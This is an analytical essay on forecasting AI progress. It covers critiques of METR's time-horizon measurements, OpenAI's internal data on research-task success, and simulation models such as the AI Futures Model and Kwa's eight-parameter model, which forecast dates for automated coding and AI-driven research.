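Fithian and Nguyen assume that METR's tasks represent real ones and that human time is a meaningful, well-measured quantity. Witkin disputes both assumptions in *Against the METR graph*. He concludes that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

Witkin's case against the tasks starts from METR's own list of differences between its tests and real work. A program scores every answer, so the tasks can't require much open-ended judgment. The AI doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and is seldom punished for a single mistake. Its surroundings mostly stay the same unless it changes them. In its original paper, METR turned such differences into 16 "messiness" factors, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the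 tasks. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

The 30% figure is from a paper whose newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it provides little evidence about how well current systems perform. The messiness scores are more lasting evidence for Witkin's point. Second Thoughts notes that METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found fairly consistent results across the range of messiness it tested, but much professional work is messier than that.

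Witkin also objects that some solutions may have been in the models' training data. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, which supplied most of the longer tasks in METR's original set, have public solutions that a model could repeat from memory. But leaving out the public tasks, as METR did for Opus 4.6, delays a forecast by only about three months if newer models don't benefit more from memory than older ones.

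Witkin mainly criticizes the human times. For 97 HCAST tasks, METR used 286 successful attempts, about three per task, by people it had recruited mainly through its staff's professional contacts. Witkin says this group is too small and unrepresentative to estimate how long software engineers in general take. He adds that METR paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work.

The pay scheme also included bonuses for success and speed, which weaken the last objection. Suppose a worker earns $50 an hour on a task that people finish in four hours on average. By the formula Witkin describes, the worker would get a $100 bonus for succeeding and another $200 for being the fastest, compared with $50 for working an extra hour. Workers with a chance of being fastest do better by hurrying, but the objection still has some force for slower workers who have no chance, because they earn more by taking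 longer.

His complaint about the sample is right for individual horizons. It matters less for the growth rate, because errors in the human times barely change that rate unless they vary with task length.

METR accepts part of the criticism. Its tracker describes a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. AI agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR also measured horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

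### Whether half is enough

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is a critic of the field's more confident forecasts. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the care with which METR had built its tasks but rejected human time as a measure of difficulty. At the time, AI models could write complex programs but could still miscount the letters in a word, a task that takes a person seconds. Fithian and Nguyen partly answer this objection for software, where their results show that human time predicts AI success well. But they also cite studies of video understanding and of a broad range of economically relevant tasks in which human time predicted success poorly, so a time horizon may not be a useful measure for that kind of work.

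A year later, when METR published its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that the chart doesn't address reliability. On the curve, requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon sharply. With β at 0.6, an AI whose 50% horizon is 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about three hours, a 95% horizon of about half an hour and a 99% horizon of under five minutes.

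METR replies that it can't measure a 99% horizon well. Doing so would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could determine the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to do the same, which is plausible but is another extrapolation.

A 50% success rate can still be valuable when a person can check the result quickly and discard the failures. Running the AI again after each failure improves the odds, but by less than it would if the attempts were independent, because an AI tends to repeat its result on a given task. Three independent attempts, each with a 50% chance, would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time.

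Marcus also pointed out that METR hadn't run out of tasks at the 80% level. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, well within the range of METR's tasks. The 80% figure is therefore a better basis for comparing recent models with real work, and it is also closer to what most employers need.

METR tried to address the lack of judgment in its tasks with a report by Kinniment and colleagues, published on 20 November 2026. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The report also found that performance on automatically checkable tasks was still rising exponentially.

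The difference probably arises because companies train models by reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can immediately check an answer. Nobody can quickly score the choice of a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI's effects will arrive gradually, welcomed the new evaluations and said the weak results didn't surprise him. Two tests can't establish how fast judgment is improving, but they give METR a starting point for measuring it.

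### Success on real research tasks

Company records avoid the problem of artificial tasks because they cover work that employees needed done. In September 2026, OpenAI published a first set of results from such records in *Research acceleration*. It used an AI agent to classify its researchers' sessions with coding agents as successes or failures, excluded sessions with unclear outcomes, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

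OpenAI said in the same post that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two statements are compatible because an agent working under human direction can contribute to a task lasting several days even if it can't finish most shorter ones alone.

A November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has estimates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

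| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. For broader categories of work, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication and 58% for analysis between August and October.

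In October's figures, doubling the length of a task reduced the odds of success by a factor of about 1.6. Switching from monitoring to writing the code reduced them by a factor of 11, about as much as five doublings of length. Monitoring requests may be shorter, which could explain part of the difference. Still, a single horizon for "research" leaves out much of what determines whether the AI will succeed.

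Naam, a technology writer, used the company data to test forecasts based on benchmarks. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He then estimated the 80% horizons that METR's tests would imply for current models, using the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The implied horizons were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times his estimates from the company data.

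The 16-minute figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and for failures in the tools the agents used. Naam says this uncertainty doesn't change his main conclusions. The implied benchmark figures are less certain, because they come from a conversion rule fitted to older models rather than from running current models on METR's tasks.

### What could explain the gap

METR and OpenAI may measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a project, while an experienced researcher may already know which file contains the fault. The same repair could take a newcomer two hours and the expert 12 minutes, so the same AI would have a much longer horizon by METR's measure. Naam cites an estimate that this could account for a factor of up to ten. If the factor is ten and OpenAI's time estimates assume an expert, the unexplained gap shrinks from 33-fold to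 about threefold.

The AI may also lack information that the researcher has but didn't write down. METR's task instructions contain nearly everything needed, whereas a colleague's request may depend on last week's meeting or an unstated preference. This limits the AI's usefulness, though better access to documents and conversations would partly solve the problem.

Vague and impossible requests lower an 80% horizon much more than a 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests fail regardless of length. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the AI must succeed on 94% of the rest. With β at 0.6, the measured 80% horizon falls by four fifths, while the 50% horizon falls by about a third. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, so the 33-fold gap depends heavily on how accurately he estimated the share of such requests. He doesn't describe a similar adjustment for Google.

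Errors in the estimated human times work in the same direction. If some 20-minute tasks end up in the two-hour group and vice versa, success appears to depend less on task length than it does. This flattens the fitted curve and moves the 80% horizon further below the 50% horizon. METR's measured times contain such errors too, but all of OpenAI's times are estimates.

These explanations mostly concern the level of the horizon. A constant factor between test tasks and real work would delay the forecast dates without changing the slope of the trend. Naam argues that the growth rates differ too. He finds that OpenAI's horizon on real work, at 80% success, grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Google published figures for only one period, so its data can't confirm this.

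OpenAI's four published percentages allow a rough check. If the two groups stand for tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's type of curve gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, AI performance on real work seems to have improved almost as fast as on METR's tests, where the doubling time was 3.6 months, according to The Information. At 80%, it barely improved, which fits Naam's reading. The match with his figure of 16 minutes is partly luck, because he used more detailed data and adjusted them.

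The 50% result is much more robust because it lies close to the groups OpenAI measured, while the 80% result extends the curve to tasks about a tenth as long. If October's success rate on the longer tasks were 34% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 20 minutes. At 36%, it would be 13 minutes, which would mean no growth since March.

Both growth rates are uncertain because researchers change what they delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from such changes. Researchers who learn what agents do well will send them more of that work, which raises the success rate even if the model hasn't improved. They may also give a better model harder and vaguer work, which hides progress. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to give successive models the same sample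 of past requests.

The evidence for a gap in level is strong, while the evidence for a gap in growth is weak at 50% success and suggestive at 80%. A gap in growth would greatly change a forecast. The time horizon on real work would have to double five times to go from 16 minutes to the roughly nine hours that Naam derives from the benchmarks. That would take less than two years at METR's 131-day rate, but about eight years at one doubling every 19 months.

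## Simulation models that turn inputs into dates

A simulation model can allow for changes that a calendar trend misses, such as companies buying fewer chips or AI taking over AI research. Two forecasters can also see more easily where they disagree, because each assumption has its own number. But a simulation has more assumptions to get wrong, and changing them has moved the best-known forecasts by years.

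### From brain estimates to research feedback

Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors model estimates when somebody could afford to train an AI comparable to the human brain. Its median date for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Cotra's model assumes that AI doesn't help with research, so an AI that could do half of a company's research in 2040 would not bring the date forward.

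Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 added AI's help with AI research. It kept a training requirement based on the brain, but split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks that AI takes over as effective compute grows. One key input is the gap between the effective compute needed to automate 20% of the tasks and that needed to automate all of them. As AI does more of the work, research speeds up and AI crosses the rest of the gap sooner. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 for AI that could automate all cognitive labour, and a median of 3.6 years to get there from AI that could automate 20% of it.

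The AI Futures Project gives 2040 for Davidson's parameter values. This differs from 2045 probably because 2040 comes from a single run and 2045 is the median of many. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected. Updating those inputs without changing the equations moved the forecast about a decade earlier, to medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, an Epoch AI model that sets the training requirement in the same way, gives 2034 with its median parameters.

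### When feedback makes growth accelerate

Most of these models share an equation from the economics of growth. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the researcher Thomas Kwa writes it as

$$S'=R\,S^{1-\beta}$$

where *S* is software efficiency, *S′* is how fast it improves and *R* is research input. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *S* gives the growth rate:

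$$\frac{S'}{S}=\frac{R}{S^{\beta}}$$

Suppose β is 0.5. Once software is 16 times as efficient, the same research input produces only a quarter of the original growth rate, so the company has to quadruple its research input to maintain that rate. For the same reason, a one-time doubling of research input doubles the growth rate only at first. If the input otherwise keeps growing as before, growth eventually returns to its old rate, with software four times as efficient as it would have been.

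If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, software progress feeds back into research. Better software lets those chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, so research input rises with *S*. If it rises as *S*^α, the growth rate of *S* is proportional to *S*^(α−β). Growth accelerates if α is greater than β and slows if α is smaller. α is usually well below one, because extra researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same chips.

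Modellers often use the ratio *r* = α/β, which makes the condition for acceleration *r* > 1. Each doubling of research input then takes *b* times as long as the one before:

$$b=2^{1/r-1}$$

With *r* = 2, *b* is 0.71. If the first doubling takes a year, all later doublings together take about 2.4 more years, at which point the equation gives an infinite result. Something outside the equation has to stop the growth before then. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Progress can still be fast, because companies also keep adding chips.

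Nobody has measured *r* well. The AI Futures Project's model for *AI 2027*, its scenario of April 2025, used 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another. In Kwa's model, α can't exceed 0.35 and β can't fall below 0.3, so *r* is above 1 in only a small part of the allowed range. Much of the difference probably comes from how the modellers treat experiments. Kwa's model includes compute as a separate research input, and better software doesn't produce more chips, whereas the *AI 2027* model included only labour.

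### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The new model takes as given how the leading AI company's compute and human workforce change over time, and then repeats a cycle. Effective compute determines how much of the coding AI can do and how good its *research taste* is, meaning its skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Human and AI coders and the compute set aside for experiments determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each. The research equation converts this into gains in software efficiency. The model then multiplies software efficiency by training compute to get the new effective compute.

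The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute is enough to automate coding. Cotra estimated a compute requirement from the brain, whereas the AI Futures Project used METR's time horizons. The forecaster chooses the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model extends the horizon trend until it reaches that length. The model treats the horizon as a function of effective compute, so the projected horizon grows more slowly if chip purchases slow and faster when AI speeds up research.

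In the first stage of a run, AI gradually takes over coding. The stage ends with the Automated Coder, defined as an AI that could use 5% of a company's compute to replace all its human coders and get as much done as they would without AI. After that, more coding labour helps less and less, because the company can't run experiments fast enough to use it.

The next stage therefore depends mainly on research taste. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the company's best human researcher. Its length depends on how good AI's taste is when coding becomes fully automated, how fast that taste improves, and how much a shortage of experiment compute slows the company.

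Human researchers are then obsolete and AI improves itself. The run continues to superintelligence, which the project defines as an AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. This takes months in some runs, but in others the feedback dies out and superintelligence comes only once more compute is available.

The fastest runs usually have what the project calls a *taste-only singularity*, in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. At the median settings, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. But doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and 17% are at least as aggressive as the old *AI 2027* model.

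Those percentages come from *Monte Carlo* simulation. A computer draws a value for every uncertain parameter from a range the forecaster specified, runs the model, records the dates of the milestones and repeats the process with new values. The median forecast is the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone. The spread of dates reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the parameters, but not the chance that the equations are wrong.

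The runs also reflect assumptions about which parameters are correlated. The AI Futures Project assumed that if AI's coding improves quickly, its research taste probably does too. Runs that automate coding early therefore tend to have fast takeoffs as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, wasn't sure this was right, because a late Automated Coder would arrive in a world with far more chips, which could make the following stages faster.

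Only some of the parameter values are based on data, and the project calls the others "intuitive guesses". Its forecasters also adjust the model's output. With Eli Lifland's values, the model's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030. He adjusted this to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data, and gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. He also raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

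The 80% interval spans almost 60 years, which makes the median look much less impressive. The model is more useful for finding out which assumptions lead to an early date rather than a late one.

### Why the shape of the curve matters

The most sensitive assumption in the December model was whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. If the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes *q* times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take

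$$t=D\,\frac{1-q^n}{1-q}$$

Going from 12 hours to 2,000 takes 7.4 doublings. With a first doubling of four months, the waits are:

| Each doubling compared with the last | 2,000 hours (one working year) | 20,000 hours (ten working years) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 41 months | 71 months | never |
| The same | 30 months | 43 months | never |
| 5% shorter | 25 months | 34 months | 80 months |
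| 10% shorter | 22 months | 27 months | 40 months |
| 15% shorter | 19 months | 22 months | 27 months |

Past data can hardly distinguish these rows, because the first few doublings take nearly the same time in all of them. The differences become large when the target is distant or the first doubling is long. METR reports that in the full model, the corresponding parameter alone could move the Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2049.

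When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating curve with a plain exponential and kept his other values, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. Using the recent doubling time of about four months then brought it back to 2030. A forecaster who rejects the accelerating curve can therefore get an early date by assuming the recent trend will continue.

The AI Futures Project has a theoretical argument for acceleration. If an AI's horizon is the task length beyond which a company would do better to hire a person, then an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

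METR instead defines the horizon by how often the AI succeeds, whether or not a person would do better. An AI could outperform every human on a ten-year task and still fail at it more often than at a ten-minute task, so its measured horizon would be finite. The argument also doesn't establish when the acceleration would start. The curve could stay exponential up to 2,000 hours and bend only later, which would make the project's forecast for coding too early.

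### titotal's critique and the reply

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the physicist and blogger titotal, raised this problem before the AI Futures Model existed. It examined the equations and code behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The scenario's timeline model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. Each forecaster gave about 40% probability to an exponential curve for the time horizon and about 40% to a "superexponential" one, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last.

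With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the superexponential curve reaches infinity after 45 months, before the end of 2029. This date doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start. In the 10% row of the table above, starting from one second instead of 12 hours would delay the 2,000-hour horizon by only about 15 months. A Reddit user tested the actual code by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because many runs used other curves.

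The model's date also depended little on the target horizon. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. According to titotal, this 80-fold difference changed the date by about six months on the superexponential curve with Jurkovic's median values, compared with about four years on METR's original exponential trend.

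One reason the project gave for the shape was that going from week-long tasks to year-long tasks might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week, because a year-long project needs few skills that a week-long one doesn't. Each step is about six doublings, and 0.9^6 is 0.53, so the 10% figure is consistent with this guess. But titotal doubted the guess. An amateur with tutorials can often finish a week's work, but a year's work usually takes experience, and AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

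The curve labelled "exponential" accelerated too, because the model applied a speed-up from AI-assisted research to every curve. titotal extended that speed-up back to earlier years and found it implied research was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

Some of the criticism was about differences between the code and its description. The project's preferred version of the model started from the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. In the write-up, a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores put that date between early 2026 and early 2027 with 80% probability. The code instead used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves, and Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first called this discrepancy a falsehood, then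 withdrew the word after finding the forecasters' dates in a table in the write-up.

A widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model either. Its caption described each doubling as 15% easier, while the model used 10%. Lifland checked the graph against simulations in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027 and agreed that it did not represent them.

titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both had three adjustable numbers and both fitted almost perfectly. One reached infinity by 2030, when the other had reached only a few months. This seems the most important result in the critique, because it doesn't depend on any mistake in the code. The data available in 2025 could not choose between the curves, so the forecasters' beliefs about the shape had to.

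In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project acknowledged important limitations and "a few outright errors". Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had identified moved the median date for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's values and the simpler version of the model. But the AI Futures Project rejected most of the criticisms and denied that the mistakes made the model "bad". It also argued that combining intuition with a model is better than relying on intuition alone, which it described as the alternative to modelling.

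That is a fair defence of building a model, but it doesn't show how much the public should have trusted this one. A correction of more than two years is large for a forecast whose original median was about two years away. But titotal's objections give little support to a confident forecast of slow progress. Most of the six possible curves titotal drew reached a superhuman coder within ten years, though titotal endorsed none of them and pointed out that most assumed current trends would continue.

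### Why the December 2025 forecast was later

The AI Futures Model had a much later date than its predecessor. With every parameter at its median, the *AI 2027* model using the accelerating curve reached the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model reached it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
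| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years | Corrected equations and a more cautious estimate |
| The leading company's compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year | New projection of inputs |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year | New part of the model |
| Updated parameters, mostly for time horizons | 1 year | 0.6 years from slower measured progress, the rest judgement |

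Part of the largest change came from the research equation. Without realising it, the modellers had in effect set β to zero in the old model, so a lasting doubling of research speed permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. They had also estimated how much AI would help before full automation by interpolating between its help at the time and its help at the milestone. A bug made these estimates too high, and their choice of interpolation method raised them by about as much again.

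Only about seven months of the five-year delay clearly came from new measurements of AI. The project said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. People who had treated the 2027 date as if it came directly from the data were therefore relying partly on an error in the equations.

### METR's eight-parameter model

Kwa took the opposite approach to the complexity of the AI Futures Model. By his count it had 33 parameters, and he thought its forecasts depended far too much on the definition of a time horizon. His own version, which he built in about 15 hours and published in February 2026, has eight and doesn't use time horizons at all. It combines the research equation with this formula for research input:

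$$R=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}$$

*L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ set how much research input rises with extra labour and extra compute. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI does 75% of the tasks, the same people can put four times as much effort into each remaining task. This applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole job.

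The automated share follows an S-shaped curve, much like METR's curve for task success:

$$\log\frac{f}{1-f}=v\log\frac{CS}{E}$$

*E* is the effective compute at which AI does half the tasks, and *v* describes how readily further gains turn into automation. Kwa assumed that AI was doing between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026 and that 1/*v* is between 1.5 and 4.2. He based these values on other models and conversations with researchers.

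A rough calculation shows how the model gets from inputs to a date. At first, software efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. With a starting share of 37.5% and 1/*v* = 2.85, the middle of each range, reaching 99% automation takes about two million times as much effective compute. At 13-fold growth a year, that takes 5.7 years and gives a date in the autumn of 2031, close to the full model's median of 2032.

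The same calculation gives the beginning of 2029 when 1/*v* is 1.5 and the spring of 2034 when it is 4.2. High values of 1/*v* give even later dates in the full model, where growth in compute and staff slows after 2029. METR finds that the median date in that model moves to 2036 when 1/*v* exceeds about 3.6. A high β causes similar delays. The remaining parameters matter less, so disagreements about Kwa's forecast are mostly about 1/*v* and β.

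| | AI Futures Model | METR's simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 | 8 |
| Software progress | Inferred from time horizons | Entered directly |
| Full automation of coding | Possible | Never quite reached |
| Research taste | A separate skill | Not modelled separately |
| Accelerating time horizons | Allowed | Left out |
| Stages after automated research | Simulated up to superintelligence | Not covered |

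Most of the simplifications make progress slower, but multiplying labour by compute, which economists call a *Cobb–Douglas* function, makes it faster because enough compute can make up for any shortage of labour. The AI Futures Model limits this substitution, but Kwa found that this makes little difference unless automation is very fast.

In this model, automating 99% of tasks raises the effort on each remaining task 100-fold, but because α is about 0.2, research output rises only about 2.6-fold. Most of the 300- to 3,000-fold increase in output that the model predicts by 2035 has to come from other sources, mainly compute. Slower growth in chips would therefore be a serious problem for the forecast.

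Kwa's result shows that an early-2030s date for nearly complete automation doesn't require accelerating time horizons or superhuman taste. He also concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because by a wall he means that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030 while companies find no new methods worth spending on, which is much of what sceptics expect. He also based his model on the AI Futures Model and took some of his values from similar work, so the two models aren't independent. He wanted to test his model on earlier years, but AI did too little AI research before 2025 for the test to mean much.

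### April 2026: faster measurements and a lower requirement

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, partly because of new data. METR had measured Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the models' time horizons continued the fast trend that began in 2024. METR's revised tasks had also made the past trend steeper, and the forecasters had re-examined existing results.

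Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This changed the target, not the measured trend. An impressive model may justify a lower target, but much of what made Opus 4.6 impressive was already reflected in METR's results, so there is some risk of counting the same evidence twice.

Assuming a constant doubling time makes it possible to compare the two effects. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, so reaching three working years would take about 12.3 more doublings. Shortening each doubling by 1.5 months saves about 18 months. Lowering the target from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which saves about six more months. Both savings are smaller in the full model, where later doublings are faster. Lifland's median moved about as much as Kokotajlo's, and the update reports no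 similar cut to his target, which also suggests that the doubling time mattered more.

### August 2026: uplift and revenue as anchors

By August the project had accepted two of the main objections to using time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that disagreement about the curve's shape could produce vastly different forecasts. They kept time horizons as one way to estimate the effective compute required and added coding uplift and company revenue as alternatives.

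Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it, so an uplift of 1 means no help. The forecasters therefore extrapolate uplift minus one. Going from 1.25 to 1.5 doubles the gain from AI, as does going from 2 to 3. If that gain doubles every *D* months, the wait is

$$t=D\log_2\frac{U_{\text{target}}-1}{U_{\text{now}}-1}$$

Kokotajlo put current coding uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time of the gain (uplift minus 1) at five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this gives a date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

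The target matters much less here than it does for time horizons. The full model gives an uplift of 32 at the Automated Coder, and using that figure as the target delays the date by less than four months. The starting value matters more. A current uplift of 1.2, the upper figure from a METR study, gives May 2029, while an uplift of 4, the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff, gives September 2027. Lifland and colleagues believed that the METR figure was biased downwards and the survey figure probably upwards.

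Using uplift also requires an assumption about when a company could do without its programmers. A 20-fold speed-up doesn't prove that it could, because they may still do an essential 5% of the work. The full model deals with this by letting the automated share of coding tasks eventually reach 100%. It uses the current uplift and its doubling time to calculate how much more effective compute that will take. The doubling time also shortens as the milestone approaches, which probably explains why Kokotajlo's final median was earlier than the simple calculation's result.

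For the revenue anchor, the AI Futures Project fitted the leading AI developer's annualized revenue (the last month's revenue times 12) to the ECI. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI, which was about a year's progress. The forecasters expected this to slow soon and put their median for current growth at five- to sevenfold a year. They also guessed how much revenue a company would have when it built an Automated Coder. At sixfold growth, a guess ten times too low makes the date about 15 months too early. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much compute a company uses to serve customers, so it measures coding ability rather indirectly.

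All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the values for each anchor and the rest of the model is the same. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland saw those of the simple uplift model first, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

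Each forecaster weighted the three anchors, with most weight on uplift, and then adjusted the result:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median for the Automated Coder | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Since April, Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier by about seven months and Lifland's by about six. These shifts are small compared with the gap of more than two years between their medians, even though both men use the same equations. Their upper limits are 40 years apart, mostly because they disagree about what the model might have missed.

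The August version also changed what happens after coding is automated. The company must now train a model with a new algorithm before its AI improves, whereas earlier versions let the algorithm improve the AI immediately. This change lengthens the fastest takeoffs. New data from a forthcoming test of research taste had the opposite effect, because it led Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves.

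The forecasters also clarified what their dates meant. Some had assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, although the model's documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns. From August, all the dates were conditional on AI progressing at the fastest technically feasible pace, so a government that expects to restrict training should expect later dates. The AI Futures Project published its next timelines update on 10 November 2026.

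## Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project wrote its November 2026 update in response to an estimate METR had published five days earlier. METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the increase came from AI. Forecasters can use such an estimate to work out how much a trend fitted to earlier years understates the current pace. A milestone four years away at the old pace is two years away at twice that pace, and closer still if the pace keeps rising.

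### METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes work its staff did at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

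METR interviewed about 15 key staff and saw a wide range of internal records. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and the amount of code staff produced. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

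METR estimated the 1.9-fold acceleration (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) by comparing how fast Anthropic's scores on AECI, the company's version of the ECI, rose before and after October 2025. The newest data points come from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

That interval allows for noise in the scores but not for METR's choices about how to analyse them. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The milestone four years away would take just over three years at 1.3 times the earlier pace, or 16 months at 3 times.

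Unreleased models matter here because the evidence from public ones is more ambiguous. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon was only slightly above the existing trend and its 80% horizon was on or just below it. Mythos Preview then scored much higher. thezvi acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate. A single jump brings every later milestone forward by the same number of months, whereas a steeper slope brings distant milestones forward by more. The unreleased models fit a steeper slope better, but there are only three of them.

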